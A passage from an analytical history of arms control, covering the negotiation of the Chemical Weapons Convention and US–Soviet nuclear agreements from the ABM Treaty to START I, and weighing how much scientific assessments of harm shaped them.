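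The comparison shows that an agreed assessment is not enough to produce a treaty. It cannot show that governments could have agreed a treaty without knowing the harm, because they had known it since 1915 and had already banned the use of gas in 1925. The 1969 report was itself partly a response to events. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The Prevention of CBW* (1971) attributes the concern of those years above all to the American use of chemicals in Vietnam, but also to accidents and scientists' protests.

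### Drafts without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The Soviet bloc offered a draft in 1972 that left each state to check its own compliance, with the Security Council as a last resort, and most Western governments found this unacceptable. In 1974 Japan suggested starting with some chemicals and adding others as inspection methods improved, which would have tied the pace of the ban to science, but only to the science of detection. Britain's 1976 draft provided for on-site inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

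American and Soviet negotiators also met privately from 1976 and agreed that a ban should be comprehensive. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the body that implements the treaty in India, traces several of the treaty's elements to their working group, including control of precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons. The two governments suspended the talks in 1980 as relations worsened.

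Alleged chemical attacks then held the negotiations back. The United States accused Vietnamese and Lao forces of using toxins ("yellow rain") with Soviet help, and accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. A UN team could not enter Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, so it interviewed refugees and other witnesses in neighbouring countries and tested samples whose origin it could not establish. It reached no conclusion. *Visible Fruits*, a 1982 editorial from Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, blamed the accusations for much of the deadlock. Most participants at a Pugwash workshop in Geneva that March thought the published evidence far too thin to support them. An agreed scientific finding might have helped, but it would have addressed who had cheated rather than the risks of the weapons.

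### The American draft and the Soviet reversal

On 18 April 1984 the United States presented a full draft treaty. Any party could demand an inspection of another's government and military sites at 48 hours' notice, and the other could not refuse. A panel of five states, including both superpowers, would decide whether to send inspectors. A party could refuse inspection of other sites, because the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches of private property.

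Moscow dismissed the draft immediately, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A Soviet text of the time on the Marxists Internet Archive calls it a ploy to rule out further progress. There was some reason for suspicion, since a government can safely demand what it expects its rival to refuse, and the Reagan administration was also seeking money for new "binary" weapons, which carry two less toxic ingredients that mix on the way to the target. Supporters argued that the programme would push Moscow to accept inspection, and Congress funded it in 1985. Even so, the American draft became the basis of the "rolling text", the shared draft that negotiators updated after each session, with disputed wording in brackets.

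The American approach predated the UN investigation of chemical attacks in the war between Iran and Iraq, although the draft appeared three weeks after the UN specialists first reported on them. The United States had already submitted an outline in February 1983. Iran first complained to the UN about chemical weapons on 3 November that year, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984).

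The Soviet position changed in stages:

- In 1982 Moscow accepted regular international inspection of the destruction of stocks.
- In February 1984 it agreed that inspectors could stay at destruction sites permanently.
- In early 1987 it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and then announced that it had stopped making them.
- On 6 August 1987 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted mandatory inspections on request, with no right of refusal.

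That October, representatives of 51 states visited the Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany. In December Moscow said its stockpile was no more than 50,000 tons. NATO estimates had usually been higher, some of them 300,000 tons or even 700,000, but by the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly lowered its own estimate to about 50,000.

Bernauer attributes the reversal basically to internal changes in the socialist countries, which points to Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as leader in 1985 as the trigger. Strategic calculation may also have contributed. American workers began final assembly of binary shells in December 1987, and Soviet leaders had good reason to want a treaty that would stop production. But the first Soviet concessions came before Congress had paid for any binary weapons, and the largest came as part of a much wider opening to the West, so the change in leadership probably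 mattered more. Nothing in Bernauer's account suggests that new findings about the effects of gas played any part.

### Gas in the Iran–Iraq war

Iraq reportedly first used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in 1981, and from 1984 it used them on a large scale to halt Iranian offensives. UN specialists who went to Iran in 1984 found evidence of mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun, but did not say who had used them. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* describes how a Spanish doctor, Manuel Dominguez, examined Iranian patients in European hospitals for the UN in 1985 and confirmed the use of mustard gas. The Security Council said it was "appalled", but its statement did not blame Iraq either. Iran later quoted the statement in a letter published by Iran Watch (2002).

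*Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists* reports that the 1986 mission unanimously found that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons, and warned that the attacks were growing more intense despite UN appeals.

Iraq then used chemical weapons increasingly against civilians. A 1987 attack on the Iranian town of Sardasht killed 130 people and injured 8,000, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devasted Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024). On 16 March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja as part of a campaign against Kurdish rebels allied with Iran. The Bulletin puts the death toll at about 5,000, while Arms Control Law's *Thinking of Halabja Today* (2013) cites Human Rights Watch, which documented more than 3,200 deaths. Iraq's ambassador in London blamed Iran, and some intelligence sources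 said Iran was responsible for some of the deaths. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* casts doubt on those claims, partly because the United States was leaning towards Iraq at the time.

The attacks affected the treaty talks mainly by making governments fear that chemical weapons would spread. Western and socialist countries began to control exports of relevant chemicals and equipment, especially once it was clear that Iraq had used gas. They tightened these controls after the discovery of supply lines to Iraq and later to Libya. In 1985 some Western and neutral states formed the Australia Group to coordinate their controls, and by 1989 its warning list contained more than 40 chemicals. Commentators alleged that 10 to 20 countries had chemical weapons besides the two that admitted it, though Bernauer cautions that nobody had verified most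 of these claims.

Fear that chemical weapons would spread could also make a government want its own. In 1987, France proposed letting any party hold a "security stockpile" of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tons during the ten years the treaty would allow for destroying chemical weapons. Almost every other delegation objected, because the proposal would have let states without chemical weapons acquire them under a treaty meant to abolish them. France withdrew the proposal in September 1988.

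That same month Ronald Reagan proposed an international conference on chemical weapons. Representatives of 149 states met in Paris from 7 to 11 January 1989, condemned their use and called for an early ban. To secure full attendance, governments had agreed beforehand not to use the conference to condemn Iraq. Some Arab states refused to renounce chemical weapons as long as Israel kept nuclear ones. The gas attacks clearly triggered the conference, but the Geneva negotiators made no significant progress that year on the main political disputes, including the order in which states would destroy their stocks and the rules for inspections on request.

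### Giving up the right to retaliate

In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the UN that the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons within eight years of a treaty's entry into force if the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the rest only when every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Bush also proposed large American and Soviet cuts before any treaty. Bernauer saw little new in this, since American law already required the army to destroy most of its old stock by 1997 and the administration still planned to make binary weapons.

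On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to reduce their stocks to 5,000 metric tons each, about a tenth of what Moscow had declared. Two months earlier Saddam Hussein had threatened Israel and spoken of Iraq's chemical weapons, and the White House had condemned his speech in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Iraq's Threat To Use Chemical Weapons* (Fitzwater, 1990). Bush had reportedly proposed signing such an accord before the speech, when he met Gorbachev off Malta in December 1989, though the threat may have added urgency. Strategic calculation explains the agreement better than the threat does. Both sides had more gas than they needed, much of the American stock was old, and neither side would lose an advantage if both made cuts.

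The agreement never came into force as intended. Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which argues against the wider treaty, explains that the two sides left the inspection rules for later and missed their own deadline of 31 December 1990. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments expected a fuller treaty.

Bush made a larger concession on 13 May 1991, about ten weeks after the Gulf War. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991), he promised that once the convention entered into force the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, "including retaliation". He also committed the country unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years of that date, dropping the earlier condition on the last 2 per cent. Unlike Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, Bush's concession depended on a treaty.

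Bush began the statement with the Gulf War, and the White House (1991) had cited Iraq's chemical attacks on its own citizens when it tightened export controls in March. But the right to retaliate with chemical weapons had also lost much of its value. American forces had just defeated an enemy that owned chemical weapons without using any themselves, the Soviet army was leaving central Europe, and the United States had already removed its own chemical weapons from Germany. Keeping the remaining weapons would also have given other governments an excuse to keep theirs. The war probably hastened a decision that was becoming easier to make anyway.

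The Heritage Foundation did not accept that calculation. It wanted a new treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which certain countries, including the United States, could keep chemical weapons. Bush's own commitment may also have mattered. He recalled in *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bush, 1993) that as vice president he had twice presented American proposals to the negotiators in Geneva.

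Negotiators still disagreed over inspection and the chemical industry. In June 1992 the chairman of the negotiating committee described the latest draft as an "overall compromise package" in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992).

### Lists, trial inspections and chemical companies

Scientists had begun working on inspection before the biological treaty. SIPRI's researchers gave early drafts of their work to the UN experts in February 1969. They also ran trial inspections at biological laboratories in several countries and held a symposium on verifying that factories were not making organophosphorus weapons. Organophosphorus compounds include both nerve gases and common insecticides, so inspectors need to be able to tell a weapons plant from a pesticide plant.

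The Soviet bloc once suggested banning commercial production of methyl-phosphorus compounds, from which a state could make some nerve agents. Western governments objected that this would interfere too much with legitimate industry. In 1985, Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three groups by how likely they were to be used for weapons. The treaty's three schedules, or lists, follow the same principle.

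| Schedule | Main features of the chemicals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons, their close relatives or final ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| 2 | Significant weapons potential, but no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas |
| 3 | Past weapons or possible ingredients that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used in making plastics |

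The criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* repeatedly refer to "risk to the object and purpose of this Convention". Toxicity matters because it makes a chemical useful as a weapon, and commercial use matters because it affects how inspectors can monitor production. A ranking by harm would differ from the schedules. Phosgene killed large numbers of soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because factories need so much of it. The schedules identify which chemicals need routine checks, but they don't define what the treaty bans, since an unlisted poison is also illegal if a state makes it for use as a weapon.

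In 1988 the negotiators decided to test the proposed checks in real factories. Countries from every political bloc held trial inspections and reported the results in Geneva the following year. Meanwhile, experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General worked out procedures for investigating alleged attacks and listed laboratories that could analyse samples. These experts and the teams in the Gulf both stressed that investigators needed to arrive quickly, because nerve agents are particularly hard to detect after a delay.

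Chemical companies had reason to resist the treaty, because inspections would cost them money and might reveal trade secrets. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals, nevertheless endorsed the treaty in October 1987. It asked for protection of confidential information and opposed any expansion of the planned checks. In September 1989 delegates from 66 states met industry representatives in Canberra, where the world's chemical industry gave the ban its first joint endorsement.

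Industry support made the treaty easier to apply and, Bernauer expected, easier to get through parliaments. But it doesn't explain why governments wanted a ban, because the companies became interested only when the talks sped up in 1986 and 1987 and a treaty looked possible.

### Inspection on demand

Routine checks cover declared sites, so a state could evade them by working somewhere else. Challenge inspections are meant to close that gap. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, by a technical adviser to the British delegation, recalls that negotiators first thought of them as dramatic measures of last resort. The final rules appear in two parts of the treaty, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. An inspection proceeds as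 follows:

1. A party names a site anywhere on another party's territory and submits its reasons for suspicion to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
3. The director-general gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival in the country.
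4. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state starts recording vehicles that leave the site. It must bring the inspectors to the site's perimeter within 36 hours.
5. If the two sides disagree about where the perimeter lies, they have another 72 hours to settle it. The inspectors can take air and soil samples outside in the meantime.
6. The state must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

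Even then, the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to showing whether listed substances are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to prove that what it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons. Compared with the American draft of 1984, the final treaty allows inspectors into more places but gives the inspected state more control over what they see. The treaty provides for an early watch on vehicles because a state could move a good deal of evidence in four and a half days.

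These provisions took a great deal of expertise. To make verification possible, experts had to work out which chemicals to monitor, what traces a banned process leaves and how to inspect a factory without exposing its secrets. This work did not require them to estimate how many people a chemical war might kill.

Governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections. After a suspected chemical attack in Syria, the United States and its allies launched air strikes in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

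### What the UN investigators changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention easily passes the first three parts of the four-question test. Governments had a UN report on harm, experts from rival blocs had agreed on it, and it came out long before the decisive concessions. A 1970 WHO report reached much the same conclusions. But the treaty would probably have turned out about the same without either report. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection 18 years after the UN report, and Bush gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons nearly four years after that. Neither decision had much to do with new knowledge of harm. At most, the reports helped keep the subject on the diplomatic agenda.

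In the UN investigations of the 1980s, scientists and doctors working under an international mandate established that chemical weapons had been used, which agents were involved and eventually who was responsible. They agreed on their findings and reported them before governments concluded the treaty, so the investigations could be cited as evidence that science played a larger role. However, a consensus risk assessment would also have had to estimate the danger of future attacks.

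The argument shouldn't rest entirely on that distinction. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole also revealed damage already under way, and it still affected how people saw the danger. If the investigations had changed governments' positions on a chemical treaty, they would deserve credit whatever we called them.

There is some evidence that the UN's confirmation of Iran's accusations affected how governments responded to Iraq's use of chemical weapons. The findings made Iraq's denials hard to believe and helped to justify export controls. Without them, governments could have disputed the accusations for years, as they did the yellow rain allegations, because no UN team reached the places where yellow rain was reported. The damage to the Geneva Protocol's authority was also one reason for the Paris conference.

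But the effect on governments was slow and limited. The Security Council had the first report on its agenda on 30 March 1984 (UN Security Council, *2524th Meeting*, 1984), but did not threaten to consider sanctions against future use until August 1988. By then there had been eight conclusive UN reports, by Bernauer's count, and Iraq had kept attacking throughout. The outcry over Halabja also depended heavily on evidence from non-governmental organisations, because Iraq refused to let a UN team investigate the attacks on its Kurds.

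## US–Soviet limits on nuclear forces

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit nuclear forces in 1972, when both already knew well what the weapons could do. McNamara (1967), then the American defense secretary, said in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He meant this to be reassuring, because he believed the country was safe only if it was certain to be able to do that much damage even after a surprise attack.

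A UN group that included American and Soviet experts also described the effects of nuclear weapons in a report that October. It contained little that was new to either superpower, and the two governments went on to argue about other things, mainly which weapons to count, who was ahead and how to detect cheating.

| Agreement | Main limits | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two defended sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
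| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Land-based long-range missile launchers frozen at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet; submarine launchers capped at 710 and 950 | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection, as well as satellites |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 counted warheads each | Data exchange and on-site inspection, as well as satellites |

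### The case against missile defence

An ABM system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. By 1966 the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow, and the U.S. Army had a design called Nike-X almost ready for production. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to use it to defend the whole country lightly and 25 cities more heavily. Congress had already voted money for it.

McNamara opposed a defence against a large Soviet attack. He gave his reasons to President Johnson late that year in a paper that the State Department has since published, McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Together with the 1967 speech, it gives this argument:

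1. Each superpower deters the other by keeping enough weapons to destroy it even after absorbing a first strike.
2. If one side defends its cities, the other may lose that ability.
3. The other side will therefore add missiles, warheads and decoys until it can get through again.
4. Since it can't be sure how well the defence works, it will plan for the worst plausible case and may add more than it needs.
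5. The side that built the defence has then spent a great deal of money, is no safer, and faces a larger arsenal.

The third step depends on attack being cheaper than defence. McNamara put the cost of a full Soviet defence at $20 billion to $25 billion. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years developing ways to penetrate defences, and he believed it already had the technology to defeat anything the Soviet Union was likely to build. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the US figure leaves out production.

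The attacker also benefited from the short range of the American interceptor Sprint, since one battery could protect an area only about 25 miles in radius. The defender had to choose in advance which cities to cover, while the attacker could concentrate on any target at the last moment, or explode warheads on the ground outside the defended areas and let the wind carry the fallout in. A longer-range interceptor, Spartan, would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

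The memorandum also shows the United States behaving as McNamara expected the Soviet Union to behave. He had firm evidence of a missile defence only around Moscow, but he assumed in his planning that the Soviets would defend their other major cities by the early 1970s. To ensure that US missiles could get through, he proposed speeding up a new submarine missile and deploying a land-based one, Minuteman III, with three warheads that could each hit a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs).

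McNamara was less hostile to a light missile defence. He estimated that a system costing about $4 billion might keep American deaths in a Chinese attack in the mid-1970s below two million. Johnson approved a system of that kind, and McNamara announced it in his 1967 speech. In the same speech, quoted in the University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he warned of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" if the United States went further.

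### How the argument reached Moscow

American scientists first objected to missile defence because they doubted it would work. President Eisenhower refused to put Nike-X's predecessor into production, citing his technical and military advisers' consensus that it needed more testing. The argument about arms races came from a partly different group that included the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner, many of whom were at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation. Around 1960 they developed the idea that enemies share an interest in avoiding weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Wiesner then became President Kennedy's science adviser, and others in the group took posts in the Pentagon.

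By December 1966 missile defence was one of only five major issues that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs had failed to settle, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966). A month later Johnson consulted scientists directly. The White House's *Meeting with the President* (1967) lists among those attending all four men who had served as presidential science adviser since 1957, along with Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research. York later recalled that they all advised against trying to defend the population from a Soviet attack. Johnson held back from full deployment while he sought talks with Moscow.

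Soviet officials were harder to convince. In January 1964 two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, had argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in India. Most of the Soviet scientists there thought it odd to object to a weapon that saved lives. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led a series of smaller, private US–Soviet meetings that continued the discussion. In 1967 he described mutual deterrence as an unpleasant code to live by, but one that had worked (National Security Archive, 2021).

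The best record of official Soviet resistance comes from June 1967, when Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey and had McNamara make the case over lunch. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the underlying problem, and asked what mankind would gain by banning defences while other weapons kept developing. He said he was still shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara and Johnson assured him that they wanted to limit offensive weapons as well. Kosygin then said that Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

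In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, suggested to an American official that the matter was still open. He indicated that his government had debated it at length and that opponents of an agreement kept raising technical points that a diplomat couldn't answer. The American who wrote the record, held by the National Security Archive (1967), took these opponents to be the Soviet military. Dobrynin also thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people instead of privately to Kosygin.

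Formal talks opened in November 1969, and the two sides soon reversed positions. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a history by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risk, describes how Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty on missile defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive weapons too. Three years earlier, Kosygin had called it pointless to ban defences while leaving offensive weapons unlimited.

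Persuasion is one explanation, but Soviet interests had also changed. Nixon had started building an American defence, called Safeguard, with electronically steered radars that could follow many more objects than the mechanical ones around Moscow. The Soviet Union was also adding land-based missiles while the United States was not. A treaty on defences alone would have stopped a competition that Moscow was losing and let it keep catching up in missiles.

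### The 1972 agreements and what satellites could count

A deal became possible once the two sides' nuclear forces were roughly equal. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' strategic forces, but the Soviet Union refused because it was well behind. By 1968 it was close enough to agree to talks, which President Johnson announced in July at the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed them. On 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, the Soviet Union said it was again ready to talk.

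Besides scope, negotiators disagreed over whether the limits should cover American nuclear weapons based near Soviet territory, as Moscow wanted. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise that combined a full treaty on defences with a partial limit on offensive weapons. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

The ABM Treaty let each country defend its capital and one missile field, at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that the two defences could not be expanded into a wider one. It also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The official summary in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* concludes that these limits left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through the other's defences. A 1974 protocol cut each country's two sites to one.

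The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years at levels that favoured the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, Washington could accept this because the agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States led in both. Congress was still uneasy and urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with fewer intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

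The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, so the deal depended on satellites, which both countries could by then use to photograph each other's territory. Missile silos, submarines in shipyards and giant radars take years to build and are hard to hide, but satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. This is a large part of why the negotiators limited launchers rather than warheads.

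McNamara's memorandum illustrates what remote intelligence could and couldn't determine. American analysts had counted six missile-defence complexes under construction around Moscow and a seventh that was idle, with 16 launchers planned for each. But they disagreed about whether a second system, in the north-west, was meant to shoot down missiles or aircraft. The ABM Treaty addressed this kind of doubt by banning both sides from upgrading anti-aircraft missiles for use against ballistic missiles, and by restricting the large radars that any nationwide defence would need. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards.

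The ABM Treaty was also the first to ban each party from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, as the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* notes. A joint commission handled complaints. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

According to the reference article *SALT Treaties*, the United States successfully tested MIRVs during the year's delay in talks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, five years before the Soviet Union did, and the negotiators then set no limits on them. This was a major omission, and warhead numbers kept growing. The argument against missile defences applied equally to MIRVs, because one missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which rewards striking first. The United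 States still deployed them, even though the treaty had removed much of their original purpose by limiting Soviet defences to a couple of hundred interceptors.

### The INF Treaty

In the later 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing old missiles aimed at Europe and Asia with the SS-20, which was mobile and accurate and carried three warheads. NATO governments responded in December 1979 with the "dual-track" decision. They would seek limits through negotiation and, from 1983, deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe, including 464 cruise missiles and 108 of the faster Pershing II.

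According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, President Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel the American missiles if Moscow scrapped all of its own. Moscow wanted no new American missiles in Europe and wanted British and French weapons counted on the Western side. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, and there were no INF negotiations in 1984.

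Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and over the next two and a half years he conceded most of the American terms. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he accepted intrusive inspection in principle. On 28 February 1987 he separated the INF talks from the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile defence based partly in space. In July he agreed to eliminate intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

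According to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev gave up more missiles, but they mostly threatened America's allies, and in exchange he removed a direct threat to his own country. An American Pershing II could hit Soviet territory within about ten minutes of launch, while the only American state a Soviet SS-20 could reach was Alaska.

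Satellites could not confirm the absence of a mobile missile, so the INF Treaty relied on on-site inspections. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, visited closed bases and made short-notice visits to declared sites. Each side could also continuously monitor the gates of one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked alike from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The Federation of American Scientists counts more than 450 visits by American inspectors under the treaty.

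The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. It had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile.

### START I

The United States mainly wanted to reduce the number of SS-18s, very large Soviet missiles that could each carry ten warheads accurate enough to threaten American silos. The Soviet Union wanted limits on American cruise missiles and on SDI. It argued, essentially as McNamara had to Kosygin at Glassboro, that a defence would force the other side to build more weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, removed the main obstacle in September 1989 by agreeing that a START treaty need not wait for a new agreement on defences. By then Soviet leaders badly wanted to spend less on weapons, and relations with Washington were better than they had been since 1945.

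Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. Each side then had between 10,000 and 12,000 strategic warheads, according to NTI, and had seven years after the treaty took effect to cut them to 6,000. PNND's *START I Treaty*, a summary from a network of parliamentarians, lists separate limits within that total: 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles and 1,540 on heavy missiles. To meet the last limit, the Soviet Union had to scrap half of its SS-18 launchers, at 22 a year.

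START I's warhead totals understated how many weapons bombers could carry. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* notes that a Soviet bomber could carry up to 16 long-range cruise missiles, but the first 180 bombers each counted as carrying eight. Negotiators discounted bomber weapons because bombers are slow and so poorly suited to a surprise attack. The discount would make little sense if the aim had been to reduce the damage a war would do, since a warhead delivered by bomber does just as much harm.

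Verification was stricter than in any earlier agreement on long-range weapons. The two sides exchanged full data on their forces every six months and could carry out 12 types of inspection. FAS records that the first round covered 72 former Soviet and 35 American sites.

The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing and left strategic weapons in four new states. In May 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to join the treaty, which entered into force in December 1994. The parties met its limits in December 2001, and it expired in 2009.

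### Did scientists change what governments wanted?

Strategic calculation and political openings explain most of this history. But thinkers developed the idea of arms control before governments adopted it as policy, and two political scientists argue that governments would have calculated differently without those thinkers.

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits US–Soviet arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. No leader had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so their expectations about one had to come from theories and abstract models, which these experts supplied. Adler's evidence is largely that the idea of arms control spread from Schelling, Wiesner and their colleagues to the Kennedy administration and the Pentagon, and then to the Soviet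 Union through private meetings and official talks.

The ABM Treaty is his best example. Governments do not normally promise to leave their own cities undefended, and such a promise is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Whether a defence is in a country's interest depends on how its rival will respond, which was the subject of the theory. Kosygin dismissed the argument in 1967, but within five years his government signed a treaty based on it.

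The first good reply to Adler is that many of the same experts opposed MIRVs for the same reasons, and lost because the United States was ahead in developing them. If governments follow a theory when it suits them and ignore it when it doesn't, the theory cannot fully explain their decisions.

American domestic politics also contributed to the treaty. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over a motion to block the Safeguard missile defence, after protests by people who didn't want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Because Congress might block Safeguard, the president had a strong reason to trade it for Soviet concessions, whatever he thought of Schelling's arguments. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues more broadly that people have supported arms control in order to disarm, to make war less likely, or to gain an edge over a rival, and that the ABM Treaty succeeded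 because its supporters could see it serving all three purposes.

According to the historian James Cameron, Schelling thought in 1985 that the 1972 agreements had suited his theory well, but that arms control had since "gone off the tracks". On that view, the experts deserve much less credit for the later treaties than for the 1972 agreements. But START I still reflects some of their thinking, such as in its special limits on heavy missiles.

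The evidence supports a narrower claim than Adler's. Once the two arsenals were roughly equal, cost alone would probably have led to some limit on launchers. A near-total ban on defences is much harder to imagine without the experts, because hardly anyone would have thought of defences as the problem.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines the Soviet side, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials. Evangelista concludes that scientists and doctors working across borders sometimes played a crucial part, chiefly by encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. They brought information and ideas into a closed society. In a favourable review in Physics Today, Herbert Abrams (2001) lists the main cases as the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, the ABM Treaty, and Gorbachev's decisions of the 1980s, including his halt to nuclear testing in July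 1985.

SDI is perhaps the most interesting example. Soviet hard-liners wanted to match the American programme. Physicists such as Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who were in regular contact with American critics of SDI, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. They concluded that the Soviet Union did not need to copy SDI or make other treaties conditional on limiting it. In mid-February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, made much the same argument at an international forum in Moscow. Two weeks later Gorbachev separated the INF talks from SDI.

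But Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev also recommended this in a memorandum that same month, mostly on political grounds. Many observers think the activists' influence was negligible, as the publisher's description of Evangelista's book acknowledges, and credit Reagan instead. Participants may also overrate their own influence. In Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, three scientists who took part in the contacts present them as an example for colleagues to follow, and people rarely write such articles about efforts that failed.

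The timing also limits how much the contacts between scientists can explain. Pugwash had brought the two sides' scientists together since 1957, and for much of that time Soviet policy barely changed. Evangelista explains this by arguing that outsiders in a highly centralised state have little influence until they reach the top leader, and then may have a great deal. That is plausible, but it makes the scientists' success depend on a change of leader, which is also the trigger in the strategic account.

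Both scholars' evidence concerns experts giving governments a theory of how rivals respond to each other's weapons, rather than an agreed estimate of harm. At Glassboro, Kosygin and McNamara could disagree completely about that theory without disagreeing about the damage a warhead would do to a city.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, in the middle of the INF talks, the journal Science published an important new finding about the harm nuclear war could do. The study is now known as TTAPS, after the initials of its American authors, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for months. After a war using 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the middle of continents might fall to between −15 and −25 °C. An attack on cities using only 100 megatons could have effects nearly as bad. Their simple model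 treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or heat from the oceans.

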